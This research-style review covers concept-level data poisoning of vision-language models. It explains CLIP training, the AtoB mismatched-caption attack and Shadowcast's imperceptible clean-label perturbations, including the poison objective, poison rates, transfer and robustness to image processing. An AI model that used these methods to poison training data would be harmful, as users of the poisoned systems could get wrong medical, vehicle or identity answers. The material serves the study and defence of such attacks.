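# Concept-level poisoning of vision-language models: similar concepts and concept centres in embedding space

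## Joint image-text embeddings and data poisoning

Concept-level poisoning is an attack on the training data of a vision-language model, which processes images together with text. The attacker adds a small number of image-text pairs to the data so that the trained model mistakes one concept for another. A concept is a category, such as "boat" or "dog", that the data represent through images and captions. Zhang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2025), whose tool *MP-Nav* selects concepts and examples for such attacks, give the case of a model that confuses medicine A with medicine B. Someone who photographs a packet of A and asks about it could then get the dose and warnings for B. The model would still answer questions about other medicines as usual, so the fault would be hard to notice.

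The model wrongly links images or texts of medicine A, the source concept, to medicine B, the destination concept. This error is called a misassociation, and the attacker's image-text pairs that cause it are called poison pairs. A few poison pairs can have this effect because of how these models learn to connect images with text.

### How CLIP connects images and text

The standard example is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). One neural network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a second, the text encoder, does the same for a caption. Both lists have the same length and belong to one joint embedding space, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. CLIP compares them using cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle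 between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Training proceeds in batches of $N$ pairs. Write $s_{ij}$ for the cosine similarity between image $i$ and text $j$. For image $i$, the contrastive loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_i^{I\to T} = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the image's own caption among all $N$ captions in the batch. A second loss, $\mathcal{L}_i^{T\to I}$, compares text $i$ with all $N$ images in the same way. CLIP minimises the average of the two losses over the batch.

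Take a batch of three pairs. Training acts on the nine similarities as follows:

| | "a boat on a lake" | "a dog on a lawn" | "a sheep in a field" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat photo | rises | falls | falls |
| Dog photo | falls | rises | falls |
| Sheep photo | falls | falls | rises |

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates high similarities from low ones. If the boat photo has similarities of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 with the three captions, the probabilities at $\tau = 1$ are nearly equal, at 37%, 33% and 30%. At $\tau = 0.07$, CLIP's initial value, they are 77%, 18% and 4%. CLIP adjusts the temperature during training, and OpenAI capped the factor $1/\tau$ at 100 to prevent unstable training.

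The temperature also affects how much each wrong caption contributes to the gradient. The derivative of the image-to-text loss with respect to $s_{ij}$ is $p_{ij}/\tau$ for a wrong caption, where $p_{ij}$ is the probability above, and $(p_{ii}-1)/\tau$ for the right one. In the example, the dog caption is already closer to the image than the sheep caption is, so training pushes its similarity down about four times as strongly.

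OpenAI collected 400 million image-text pairs from public sources on the internet and trained on them in batches of 32,768, which gives more than a billion wrong pairings per batch. A pairing counts as right only because the image and text were collected together, whether or not the text describes the image. If a photo of a dog comes with a caption about a boat, training raises their similarity just as it would for a correctly captioned photo.

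### Wrong results and wrong descriptions

People use CLIP's image-text similarities to search and classify images. An image search engine embeds the query and returns the images whose embeddings lie closest to it. A zero-shot classifier, which needs no labelled training examples of its classes, embeds the class names and picks the one closest to the photo's embedding. CLIP doesn't generate text, so its errors appear as wrong search results, such as dogs in a search for boats, or as wrong labels.

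Generative vision-language models, such as LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-v2, pass image features to a large language model, which then writes an answer. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) divides this process into three steps: a separate encoder processes each input, a fusion function combines the results, and a decoder produces the output. The paper calls the combined result a joint representation, which differs from CLIP's joint embedding space, where the image and text keep separate embeddings so that they can be compared.

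In a generative model, the error is a wrong description. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) tried to make models report a check engine light as a low fuel light, an error much like a wrong label. They also tried to make models describe junk food as healthy and nutritious and give reasons, an error that a ranked list cannot express.

Poisoning a generative model also affects a different part of the system than poisoning CLIP. In CLIP, poisoned image-text pairs can move the embeddings themselves. Developers usually adapt a generative model by visual instruction tuning, which is further training on images with instructions and answers. Xu and colleagues note that this typically leaves the image encoder frozen and trains the language model or the component that connects the two. The embedding of a photo of junk food then stays the same, but the poison changes what the language model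 writes about the photo.

### Poisoning, backdoors and altered inputs

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data and the victim trains the model in the normal way. Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, write the poisoned dataset as $\mathcal{X}' = \mathcal{X} \cup \mathcal{P}$, where $\mathcal{X}$ is the clean data and $\mathcal{P}$ is the attacker's examples. The resulting model works well on most inputs and fails on those the attacker chose. In concept-level poisoning, the chosen inputs are ordinary images or texts of the source concept, such as a plain photo of medicine A, so the attacker has nothing more to do after training.

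A backdoor is a wrong behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen feature, called the trigger. Carlini and Terzis use a small checkerboard patch as the trigger. The attacker wants the model to assign any image with the patch to the attacker's chosen class, and to classify the same image normally without it. The terms "backdoor" and "poisoning" overlap somewhat, because attackers commonly install backdoors by poisoning the training data. When researchers contrast the two, "poisoning" means the kind that needs no trigger.

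Perturbing an input at test time differs from poisoning because it leaves the model unchanged. The attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to one image, usually limited in size so that people won't see it, and the model misreads that image. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this kind of attack evasion and lists it separately from poisoning. A hostile prompt or image does its damage where someone enters it, whereas a poisoned model, as Xu and colleagues stress, can mislead people who ask harmless questions about unaltered pictures.

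The attacker can usually do little more than add image-text pairs to the training data. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*, Yang, He and colleagues (2022) assume an attacker who publishes pairs on social media, where the model's owner is likely to collect them. This attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or training settings and can't control the training process. The poison rate, the share of training pairs that are poisoned, has to be low because web datasets are so large. Carlini and Terzis calculate that an attacker would have to alter a million images in CLIP's dataset to match the poison rates that earlier attacks on supervised classifiers required. They reject that as unrealistic and study attacks with 100 to 10,000 times fewer poisoned images.

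Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data, and Jiang, Liang and colleagues warn that this is an easy way to implant backdoors in multimodal language models. Fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than web crawls, so a few examples can be a large share of the data. Xu and colleagues report effects from as few as 50 poison samples, but their clean training set held only 3,500 pairs. Those 50 samples equal about 1.4% of that set, a far larger share than an attacker could expect to place in a web crawl. Fine-tuning data are also of higher quality, and mismatched pairs would stand out on inspection, so Xu and colleagues require each poison image to appear to match its text. They also assume a better-informed attacker in some experiments, with access to the target model's image encoder, which is realistic for open models. In other experiments the attacker has only a different open model.

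### Measuring success and utility

For retrieval, researchers look at where the attacker's preferred items come in the result list. Hit@K is the share of queries for which a wanted item is among the first K results. MinRank is the best rank that any wanted item reaches, and lower is better for the attacker. Suppose the attacker wants searches for boats to return dogs, and a poisoned model gives these two lists:

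| Rank | "a boat on a lake" | "a boat in the harbour" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | boat | dog |
| 2 | boat | boat |
| 3 | dog | boat |
| 4 | boat | dog |
| 5 | dog | sheep |

Only the second query has a dog in first place, so Hit@1 is 0.5. Both have one among the first three results, so Hit@3 is 1.0, even though most of those results are still boats. The MinRanks are 3 and 1, with an average of 2. A high Hit@K at a large K means that wrong images appear among the top K results, but the right ones may well still be there.

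Both measures need to be compared with a clean model's results, because some images of dogs will rank high in a search for boats by chance, especially in a small image collection. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025), a later study of attacks on CLIP's pre-training, also reports Hit@1 to Hit@10. Generative models do not produce a ranked list, so the test is whether they respond to images of the source concept as if they showed the destination concept. For this test, Xu and colleagues collected 200 extra images of each source concept that they did not use to make the poison.

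Utility is the model's performance on ordinary inputs that the attack does not target. Yang and colleagues measure it as Hit@K for correct image-text pairs and compare the poisoned model with a clean one. On Flickr-PASCAL, a combination of two captioned photo collections, Hit@10 for finding images from text was 0.971 for the clean model and 0.968 after an attack on a whole concept. On COCO, another captioned photo collection, it rose from 0.836 to 0.866. These figures do not show that the poisoned model is safe, because utility is an average over many concepts and can barely change even when the model fails badly on one of them. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also aims to leave utility unchanged.

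### From one image to a whole concept

Carlini and Terzis say they were the first to study poisoning and backdoors in multimodal contrastive models. They trained CLIP-type models on Conceptual Captions, which contains 3 million captioned images from the web. For the simpler attack, they chose a random test image and a wrong class for it, then added copies of the image to the training data with captions that fit the wrong class. Three poisoned examples out of 3 million made the model misclassify the chosen image with 40% probability, which they estimated by training 32 models. With a dataset of 15 million images, 15 poisoned examples succeeded 20% of the time.

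The backdoor required more poisoned images. About 300, or 0.01% of the data, gave a success rate of around 50% with a patch that covered less than 1% of the picture. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on ordinary images.

These numbers made the threat credible, but they don't apply to whole concepts. The three poisoned examples all use one picture, which the model can memorise, and Carlini and Terzis rely on this tendency to overfit. They also took the picture from the validation set, so the training data contained no correct caption for it to counteract the poisoned ones. Ordinary photos don't contain the patch either, so the model learns nothing about it from them.

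Neither advantage exists when the target is every image of a boat or every sentence about one. The model has to apply the wrong link to examples outside its training data. The dataset may also contain thousands of clean boat pairs, which reinforce the correct link and weaken the effect of the poison pairs. This is called dilution.

In one of the backdoor experiments, an attack with 300 poisoned images was about equally strong whether the dataset held 50,000 examples or 3 million. With 75 poisoned images, the attack weakened only once the dataset exceeded a million examples. So the number of poisoned examples seems to matter as well as their share, at least above some threshold. I would not expect the same threshold for poisoning a concept, because a larger dataset also contains more clean examples of that concept, which directly counteract the poison.

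Yang and colleagues offer a closer comparison, since they ran both kinds of attack with the same number of poison pairs. They poisoned the fine-tuning of a CLIP model pretrained by OpenAI. On COCO, they first tried to make texts about boats retrieve one particular dog photo, which was in the poison pairs. Hit@10 rose from 0.036 to 0.784. They then tried to make the same kind of text retrieve dog photos in general, including ones absent from training, an attack that later work calls AtoB. Hit@10 rose from 0.116 to only 0.516, even though any dog photo now counted as a hit, which made hits by chance more likely. On Flickr-PASCAL, with sheep and aeroplanes, the gap was much smaller. Hit@10 reached 0.968 for the single image and 0.936 for the whole concept. The penalty for targeting a whole concept evidently varies with the data and the concepts, but two examples can't settle how much. Zhang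 and colleagues argue that earlier attacks worsened dilution because both the concepts and the examples were chosen at random.

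## Pairing the captions of one concept with images of another

Yang and colleagues released AtoB, the attack that *MP-Nav* builds on, in 2022 and published it at ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2023. The attacker pairs captions about concept A with photos of concept B and adds the pairs to the data used to fine-tune CLIP. After fine-tuning, a search for A tends to return photos of B.

Suppose the attacker wants searches for sheep to return aeroplanes. The attacker takes a caption such as "A white sheep and a black sheep in a field" and pairs it with a photo of a jet, then does the same with other sheep captions and aeroplane photos. The clean pairs stay in the data, so the same caption can occur twice, once with its own photo and once with an aeroplane. The victim fine-tunes the model on the mixture in the usual way. To test the attack, Yang and colleagues search with sheep captions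 that were not in the training data and check whether the results include aeroplane photos that were also not in it.

The wording of the captions varies. Some mention lambs instead of sheep, and an aeroplane may be called a plane or a jet. No single word or phrase serves as a trigger, so the model has to link the wrong photos to a meaning.

A few such pairs can have a large effect because the gradient for a matching pair, $(p_{ii}-1)/\tau$, is largest in magnitude when the model gives the match a low probability. A clean pair with a probability of 0.9 has a gradient of size $0.1/\tau$. An aeroplane photo with a sheep caption might start at 0.01, which gives $0.99/\tau$, about ten times as much. This advantage shrinks during training. As sheep captions move towards aeroplane photos, the poison pairs become more probable and the clean sheep pairs less probable, so the clean pairs' gradients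 grow and oppose the poison more strongly, which is how dilution works against AtoB.

### The three variants

Yang and colleagues test three versions of the attack. Here, $\mathcal{T}_A$ is the set of training captions of concept A, $\mathcal{X}_B$ is the set of training images of concept B, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of poison pairs.

| Variant | Poison pairs | Result the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
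| One target image | $\mathcal{P} \subset \mathcal{T}_A \times \{x^*\}$ | Searches for A return one particular image $x^*$ |
| One target class | $\mathcal{P} \subset \mathcal{T}_A \times \mathcal{X}_B$ | Searches for A return images of B, including new ones |
| Several pairs of classes | The poison pairs for $(A_1,B_1), (A_2,B_2), \dots$ together | Searches for each $A_i$ return images of $B_i$ |

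The name AtoB fits the one-class variant best, and Yang and colleagues write its goals in the form "boat2dog". The multi-pair variant uses the same construction, but one model must learn all the wrong links from a single round of poisoning.

### Results on two datasets

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with the ViT-B/32 image encoder, which cuts an image into squares of 32 by 32 pixels and processes them with a transformer. They trained for 10 epochs, or passes through the data, in batches of 128 pairs.

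Their first dataset, Flickr-PASCAL, combines about 159,000 image-caption pairs from Flickr, which have no class labels, with half of PASCAL, a set of 1,000 labelled photos in 20 classes. They tested on the other half. For the sheep-to-aeroplane attack, they added 125 poison pairs, made from 25 images with five captions each, for a poison rate of 0.08%. In the second dataset, COCO, which has about 617,000 pairs, they used 1,420 poison pairs, about 0.24%, to make searches for boats return dogs.

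| Attack | Model | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep to aeroplane (Flickr-PASCAL) | Baseline | 0.024 | 0.088 | 0.200 | 51.0 |
| | Poisoned | 0.280 | 0.864 | 0.936 | 2.2 |
| Boat to dog (COCO) | Baseline | 0.024 | 0.072 | 0.116 | 123.1 |
| | Poisoned | 0.012 | 0.212 | 0.516 | 15.3 |

On Flickr-PASCAL, the attack nearly always put an aeroplane among the first ten results for sheep. On COCO, it put a dog among the first ten results in about half of the boat searches, but hardly ever in first place. A dog appeared among the first 20 results in 82% of the boat searches.

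Part of the gap between the datasets comes from the size of the image collections. The PASCAL test set has 500 photos, 25 of them aeroplanes, so a random ranking would have an aeroplane in its top ten about 40% of the time. COCO's test set has 3,900 photos, 50 of them labelled as dogs, so the equivalent chance is about 12%. The Hit@10 of 0.516 on COCO is therefore a stronger result than a direct comparison with the 0.936 on Flickr-PASCAL suggests.

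The drop in Hit@1 on COCO probably means very little. The test set has 50 boat photos with five captions each, so the change from 0.024 to 0.012 amounts to three searches out of 250. The drop also depends on the baseline, which Yang and colleagues define as the results for randomly chosen test captions, although elsewhere they label the same kind of baseline "clean". Random captions include some about dogs, for which a dog in first place is correct. Before any fine-tuning, the pretrained model's Hit@1 was only 0.004, so compared with that model, the attack raised Hit@1 slightly. The ideal comparison would be a model fine-tuned on clean data and searched with the same boat captions.

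The attack also worked for two pairs of classes at once. On Flickr-PASCAL, one poisoned model had a Hit@10 of 0.976 for sheep-to-aeroplane and 0.552 for sofa-to-bird. On COCO, another had 0.604 for boat-to-dog and 0.516 for zebra-to-train. The two Flickr-PASCAL goals shared a model and a training run, so the large gap between their results suggests that the choice of concepts matters. Yang and colleagues then ran the one-class attack on every combination of PASCAL's 20 classes.

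Yang and colleagues also measured how well the models found the right caption for an image, and again found little loss of utility. After the one-class attack, Hit@10 was 0.980 on Flickr-PASCAL, compared with 0.984 for the clean model, and 0.935 on COCO, compared with 0.911. The rise on COCO has no obvious cause and may be ordinary variation between training runs. Yang and colleagues computed these scores within batches of images instead of the whole collection, which makes the right answer easier to find and small losses harder to detect.

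### Poison rate, training time and data

The attack still worked with less poison. At a poisoning rate of 0.03% on Flickr-PASCAL, or about 50 pairs, MinRank fell to 6. More poison made the attack more effective on both datasets.

The poison made up a far larger share of the training pairs about sheep than these rates suggest. Dilution depends mainly on the number of clean sheep pairs, and the training half of PASCAL has only 25 sheep photos with 125 captions. At the default rate of 0.08%, the attackers therefore added as many poison pairs as there were labelled clean sheep pairs. Flickr's unlabelled photos may contain more sheep, but not enough to bring the poison's share close to 0.08%.

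An experiment with smaller versions of COCO suggests the same. Yang and colleagues kept 50% or 25% of the training images in each class, held the poison rate at 0.24%, and found no relation between dataset size and success. Because the clean and poisoned data shrank together, the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed number of poison pairs would stay effective in a larger dataset, as some of Carlini and Terzis's backdoors did. Testing this would require adding clean boat pairs while keeping the number of poison pairs fixed.

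The attack performed well after one or two epochs and remained effective with further training, though its performance fluctuated. Stopping fine-tuning early would therefore give a victim little protection. The size of the image encoder also made little difference. MinRank was similar for ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, although ViT-L/14 has about three times as many parameters as either of the others.

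The number of captions per image may matter more. The original datasets have several captions for each image. When Yang and colleagues kept only one, Hit@10 for boat-to-dog on COCO rose from 0.516 to 0.712, while sheep-to-aeroplane barely changed, at 0.944. They don't explain the difference, and one run on each dataset isn't enough to show that single captions make the attack stronger.

The attack also worked when the poisoned data and the test images came from different datasets. Yang and colleagues poisoned Visual Genome, whose captions describe regions of photos. It has no class labels, so they found sheep by searching the captions for "sheep", "lamb" or "goat", and aeroplanes by searching for "plane" or "jet". On the PASCAL test photos, the resulting model had a Hit@10 of 0.960 and a MinRank of 2.0, about the same as the model poisoned on Flickr-PASCAL. A rough keyword search was therefore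 enough to build the attack. Both datasets contain everyday photos, however, so the result may not extend to very different images.

### How the two encoders change

A search for sheep can return aeroplanes because the sheep captions have moved towards aeroplane photos in the joint embedding space, the photos have moved towards the captions, or both. To find out which encoder the poison affects more, Yang and colleagues embedded the same test samples with a clean and a poisoned model and measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two embeddings.

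The results conflict on which encoder changes more. In the main experiment, image embeddings moved further than text embeddings on both datasets. With one caption per image, the distances were 0.047 for images and 0.044 for text on Flickr-PASCAL, and 0.064 and 0.047 on COCO. But when the researchers repeated the Flickr-PASCAL experiment five times, the text embeddings moved further, by 0.103 on average against 0.094 for images (paired t-test, $p = 0.0071$). The repeated runs are better evidence than a single one, so the text encoder seems to change more on Flickr-PASCAL. On COCO, the available figures suggest that the image encoder changes more.

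Neither result shows that the poison caused the difference. Two models fine-tuned on slightly different data will differ somewhat even if neither is poisoned, and Yang and colleagues do not report the distance between two clean models for comparison. The measurement is also an average over the test samples, most of which have nothing to do with sheep or aeroplanes.

A second experiment addresses the attack more directly. Yang and colleagues froze one encoder, so that fine-tuning could change only the other, and repeated the sheep-to-aeroplane attack five times. The average results were:

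| Encoder trained | Hit@1 | Hit@5 | Hit@10 | MinRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.208 | 0.861 | 0.958 | 2.4 |
| Image only | 0.130 | 0.834 | 0.955 | 2.8 |
| Text only | 0.251 | 0.754 | 0.883 | 3.8 |
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.019 | 83.6 |

Training either encoder alone was enough for the attack to work, so a victim can't prevent it by freezing the other. Training only the text encoder put an aeroplane first more often than training only the image encoder, but it also left more searches without an aeroplane in the top ten. The single run on COCO had the same pattern, with text-only training giving a better Hit@1 (0.032 against 0.008) but a worse MinRank (23.2 against 17.6).

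Yang and colleagues don't explain the pattern. One possibility is that a sheep caption that moves far enough towards the aeroplane photos also moves away from the sheep photos, so an aeroplane can rank first, while captions that move less keep their old results. If the captions stay fixed and the aeroplane photos move towards them, the aeroplanes rank a little higher in many searches, but the sheep photos are still close to the captions and hard to outrank. Yang and colleagues found that the pretrained embeddings separated images fairly well by class, whereas the captions of different classes overlapped more, which offers some support for treating images and captions differently.

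### Later uses and limits

Other researchers have since used the attack as a standard test. In *Semantic Shield*, Ishmam and Thomas (2024) evaluated a defence against the variants with one and two pairs of classes. Their main attack pairs photos of dogs with captions about boats, as in the original attack, but they call it "dog2boat" because they name the image class first. With a poison rate of 0.24% on COCO, their undefended model reached a Hit@10 of 82.0%, compared with 51.6% for Yang and colleagues. Image retrieval on ordinary inputs fell only from 75.1% to 74.7%.

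The higher success rate doesn't mean that the attack has improved, because Ishmam and Thomas used a different image encoder, trained for 30 epochs instead of 10, and tested with 100 poisoned images. Their image encoder had learned from ImageNet's labelled photos, not from captioned images as CLIP's had, so the correct links between images and captions that the poison had to overcome may have been weaker. When they poisoned two pairs of classes at once, Hit@10 for boats and dogs rose to 99.6%. Yang and colleagues also found that the attack on the first pair worked better when they added a second, on both datasets. Neither group explains why, and the attacks with two pairs used roughly twice as much poison in total.

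*ToxicTextCLIP* applies the single-image variant to pre-training, under the name mmPoison. It trained CLIP models on a million pairs, with 35 false captions for each of 24 target images. The attack made the model misclassify 15 of the targets (62.5%) on one dataset and 16 (66.7%) on another. AtoB's basic method therefore also works when a model is trained from scratch, but these tests give little evidence about whole concepts, because the target photos were in the training data.

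In the original experiments, Yang and colleagues fixed the default pairs of classes without considering how similar the concepts were. Sheep and aeroplanes, for example, have little in common. All their models were first-generation versions of CLIP, and the default image encoder has only 84 million parameters. The 2023 results therefore don't show how strongly the same poison would affect a much larger current model.

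The captions also clearly don't match their images, and a program that compares images with text can often detect this. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and use it in one of their proposed defences.

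## Poisoning with image-caption pairs that look correct

In Shadowcast, Xu and colleagues use poison pairs whose captions correctly describe what people see in the photo, unlike the visibly mismatched pairs in AtoB. The attacker hides the false link in pixel changes meant to be too small to notice. Researchers call this clean-label poison, as opposed to dirty-label poison, whose captions are visibly wrong.

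### How the altered photo misleads the model

The attacker starts with a photo of the destination concept, $x_B$, and a photo of the source concept, $x_A$. The aim is to make a poison photo, $x_p$, that looks like $x_B$ to people but has nearly the same embedding as $x_A$:

$$\min_{x_p}\ \lVert F(x_p)-F(x_A)\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert x_p-x_B\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

$F$ is the image encoder, so the first expression is the distance between the embeddings of the poison photo and the source photo. The second expression is the largest change to any single colour value in the destination photo, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that change. Xu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, so a colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255 can change by at most 8, or about 3% of the range.

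Within this limit, the attacker can change every pixel slightly. An image has many thousands of colour values, and if the attacker coordinates the changes, their effects on the embedding add up. Jain and colleagues note that multimodal models often inherit this weakness from image encoders that other developers trained earlier, so methods for fooling ordinary image classifiers can work on them too.

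In the attack that makes a model describe a check engine light as a low fuel light, a person who inspects a poison pair sees a photo of a low fuel light and a matching caption. But the encoder gives the photo an embedding close to that of a check engine light. The language model receives only this embedding, and training teaches it to respond to it with text about low fuel.

The model's answer to a question $q$ about an image $x$ is $g(F(x), q)$, where $g$ is the part of the model that fine-tuning changes. If $F(x_p)$ were exactly equal to $F(x_A)$, the model would give the same answer for both photos, whatever $g$ had learned. In practice the embeddings still differ, but similar embeddings usually lead to similar answers.

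After training, a driver might photograph a real check engine light and ask what it means. In one of Xu and colleagues' examples, the clean model's answer correctly identified a problem with the engine or emission control system, while the poisoned model's answer was to refuel soon. The attack works even though the photo is unaltered and was not in the training data. This is presumably because photos of check engine lights have similar embeddings, so the model's wrong answer for a few of them extends to the rest.

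It is less certain how well the changes escape notice. Xu and colleagues show original and altered photos side by side, and the pairs look almost identical, but their human evaluation covered the model's answers, not the photos. *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) used the same limit for a different attack and measured the structural similarity between original and altered photos, where identical images score 1. The averages for its three tasks were between 0.87 and 0.90, so the changes were subtle but measurable.

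### Comparison with mismatched captions

AtoB and Shadowcast put the false link in different places:

| | AtoB | Shadowcast |
|---|---|---|
| What the photo shows | B | B |
| What the caption describes | A | B |
| Where the encoder places the photo | Near photos of B | Near photos of A |
| What the model learns | Texts about A go with images of B | Images of A go with texts about B |

The objective for the poison photo uses only a distance between two images, with no text. But the poison pair is mismatched in embedding space, because the caption is about low fuel while the image embedding is typical of check engine lights. A program that compares images with text might therefore detect a mismatch that a person would miss. However, Li, Xiao and colleagues found in *TraceGuard* (2026) that a filter of this kind removed none of Shadowcast's poison pairs.

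Shadowcast also depends on the encoder in a way that AtoB does not. A photo of a jet with a caption about sheep is a wrong training example for any model. An altered photo of a low fuel light is harmful only if the victim's encoder places it near check engine lights; otherwise, the poison pair is a correct example. Freezing the image encoder did not stop AtoB and should even help Shadowcast, because the altered photo then keeps its misleading embedding throughout training.

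### Wrong labels and persuasive descriptions

Xu and colleagues call an attack that produces a wrong name a label attack, and one that produces a fluent but misleading account a persuasion attack. They chose two tasks for each:

| Goal | Source concept | Destination concept | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Donald Trump | Joe Biden | "Who is this person?" |
| Label | Check engine light | Low fuel light | "What does this warning light mean?" |
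| Persuasion | Junk food | Healthy and nutritious food | "Is the food in the image healthy?" |
| Persuasion | Children playing video games | Activities good for physical health | "Is this activity good for physical health?" |

The captions have to state the destination concept clearly. An ordinary caption for a photo of a salad might list the vegetables without mentioning health, which would teach the model little about healthy food. Xu and colleagues therefore used language models to describe each photo and then rewrite the description to emphasise the destination concept. In the junk food attack, a poison pair might be a photo of fruit and almonds with a text about their vitamins, fibre and protein. The text fairly describes the visible food, so someone checking it for false claims about junk food would find none.

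Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on their 3,500 clean pairs and between 5 and 200 poison pairs. They counted a label attack as successful when the answer mentioned the destination concept but not the source concept. With 30 poison pairs, or under 1% of the data, the success rate was above 60%. With more than 50, it was over 95% for Trump and Biden and over 80% for the warning lights. They also fine-tuned MiniGPT-v2, another model of the same size, and reached success rates above 50% with about 50 poison pairs.

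The persuasion attacks were harder to score because an answer can call food healthy in many ways. The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo to judge the answers, and its judgements matched those of human evaluators 99% of the time on 270 answers per task. The attack made the model's answers more favourable in both tasks. However, for about half of the test images, even the clean model described playing video games as good for physical health, so a 50% success rate on that task would mean the attack had no effect.

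Human evaluators also rated the answers for coherence and relevance to the image. The poisoned models' answers remained coherent, but were slightly less relevant in the junk food task. The evaluators were told to ignore whether health claims were true, so their ratings do not show that the answers would persuade anyone.

The published answers suggest that the poison can make a model misread an image or draw a false conclusion from an image it has read correctly. Shown a hamburger and fries, one poisoned model praised the fresh vegetables, "including broccoli". Shown a child playing a video game, another correctly named the activity but said that it improves reflexes and motor skills. A success rate that counts only the final verdict does not distinguish between these errors.

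Both kinds of attack also worked when Xu and colleagues phrased their questions in three ways that had not appeared in training. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on VizWiz and GQA, two collections of questions about images.

These attacks may have been easier because the clean pairs were general image descriptions, which probably included few check engine lights or photos of Trump to dilute the poison. Fifty poison pairs could have less effect in a dataset with hundreds of correct examples of the source concept.

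### Transfer, cropping and compression

To test the attack without the victim's image encoder, Xu and colleagues made poison photos with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2 and used them to poison LLaVA-1.5. The three models have different image encoders, different connections between image and text, and different language models. Success rates were lower than with photos made on LLaVA-1.5 itself but generally remained substantial. They rose with the number of poison pairs, except in the junk food attack with photos made on MiniGPT-v2, where adding poison did not consistently help. Poison made with LLaVA-1.5 also worked on MiniGPT-v2, though less well than poison made with MiniGPT-v2 itself.

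Xu and colleagues attribute the transfer to the known fact that changes designed to fool one image model often fool others. This suggests that different encoders respond to some of the same fine patterns. How much of the effect carries over probably depends on how similar the encoders are, but three models from 2023 are too few to establish this.

Ordinary image processing could also weaken the attack. Many developers randomly crop and resize training images, which shifts the altered pixels and could move the photo's embedding back towards the destination concept. JPEG compression discards fine detail, which is where the changes are. Neither was a reliable defence:

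| Processing before or during training | Photos made without allowing for it | Photos made to withstand it |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping and resizing | Effective in all four tasks | More effective |
| JPEG compression | Effective in three of four tasks | More effective in most cases |

The second column of results matters more for a defender, because an attacker can easily guess that developers will crop or compress images. Images may still be poisoned after either step.

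### Whether similar concepts need smaller changes

If photos of two concepts already have similar embeddings, the attacker has less distance to cover and should need smaller changes to the pixels. A rough calculation supports this. For a small change $\delta$ to the photo, the embedding moves by about $J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how strongly each colour value affects each number in the embedding. Let $D$ be the distance between the embeddings of $x_B$ and $x_A$, and let $u$ be the direction from the first to the second, as a vector of length 1. If no colour value changes by more than $\epsilon$, the embedding can move by at most $\epsilon\lVert J^\top u\rVert_1$ in that direction, so covering the whole distance requires approximately

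$$\epsilon \ge \frac{D}{\lVert J^\top u\rVert_1}$$

Suppose the denominator is 300, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1. Two photos whose embeddings are 6 units apart would need an $\epsilon$ of 0.02, or about 5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Two photos 12 units apart would need about 10 steps, which is more than Xu and colleagues allowed.

However, the denominator can differ between concept pairs. If an encoder responds only weakly to pixel changes in the direction that separates two similar concepts, the attacker gains less from their similarity. The calculation also treats the encoder as linear, which is accurate only for very small changes.

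No published measurement appears to settle the question. Xu and colleagues used the same limit for all four tasks and paired source and destination photos at random, so their results don't show how much the photos had to be altered for each pair of concepts. Zhang and colleagues later used *MP-Nav* to make Shadowcast more effective by selecting similar concepts and robust examples, but a higher success rate doesn't show how large a change was needed either. A direct test would fix how close the two embeddings must come, find the smallest $\epsilon$ that achieves it, and repeat this for many pairs of concepts.

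### Tests on newer models

Later tests of the method on newer models have mostly failed. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on vision-language models, includes Shadowcast among its 12 methods. Jian and Yang tested its feature-matching step on Qwen3-VL-2B as a baseline for their own attack. The last column gives the rate of wrong answers without the attack:

| Test | Model | Source to destination | Success | Without the attack |
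|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BackdoorVLM* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Car to banana | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| *BackdoorVLM* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Car to banana | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Jian and Yang | Qwen3-VL-2B | Trump to Biden | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Jian and Yang | Qwen3-VL-2B | Red car to blue car | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Jian and Yang | Qwen3-VL-2B | Red traffic light to green | 2.2% | 1.0% |

*BackdoorVLM* attributes the car-to-banana failures to the choice of concepts, because Shadowcast was designed to swap concepts within similar domains, and cars and bananas have little in common. That is plausible, but the benchmark did not test the attack on a more similar pair. Greater resistance in newer models can't be the only cause, because the attack failed on LLaVA-1.5, the model on which Xu and colleagues had their best-documented success. The poison rates were also similar, at about 1%.

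Another explanation is that correct examples diluted the poisoned ones. The benchmark's designers kept correct examples of cars in the training data for this task so that a backdoored model would call a car a banana only when the trigger was present. Shadowcast has no trigger and is meant to work on every photo of a car, so these examples taught the model the opposite of what the attack required. Other attacks in the benchmark did produce the same swap. One that used a faint cartoon overlay as its trigger succeeded 70.2% of the time on LLaVA-1.5 and 36.3% on Qwen2.5-VL.

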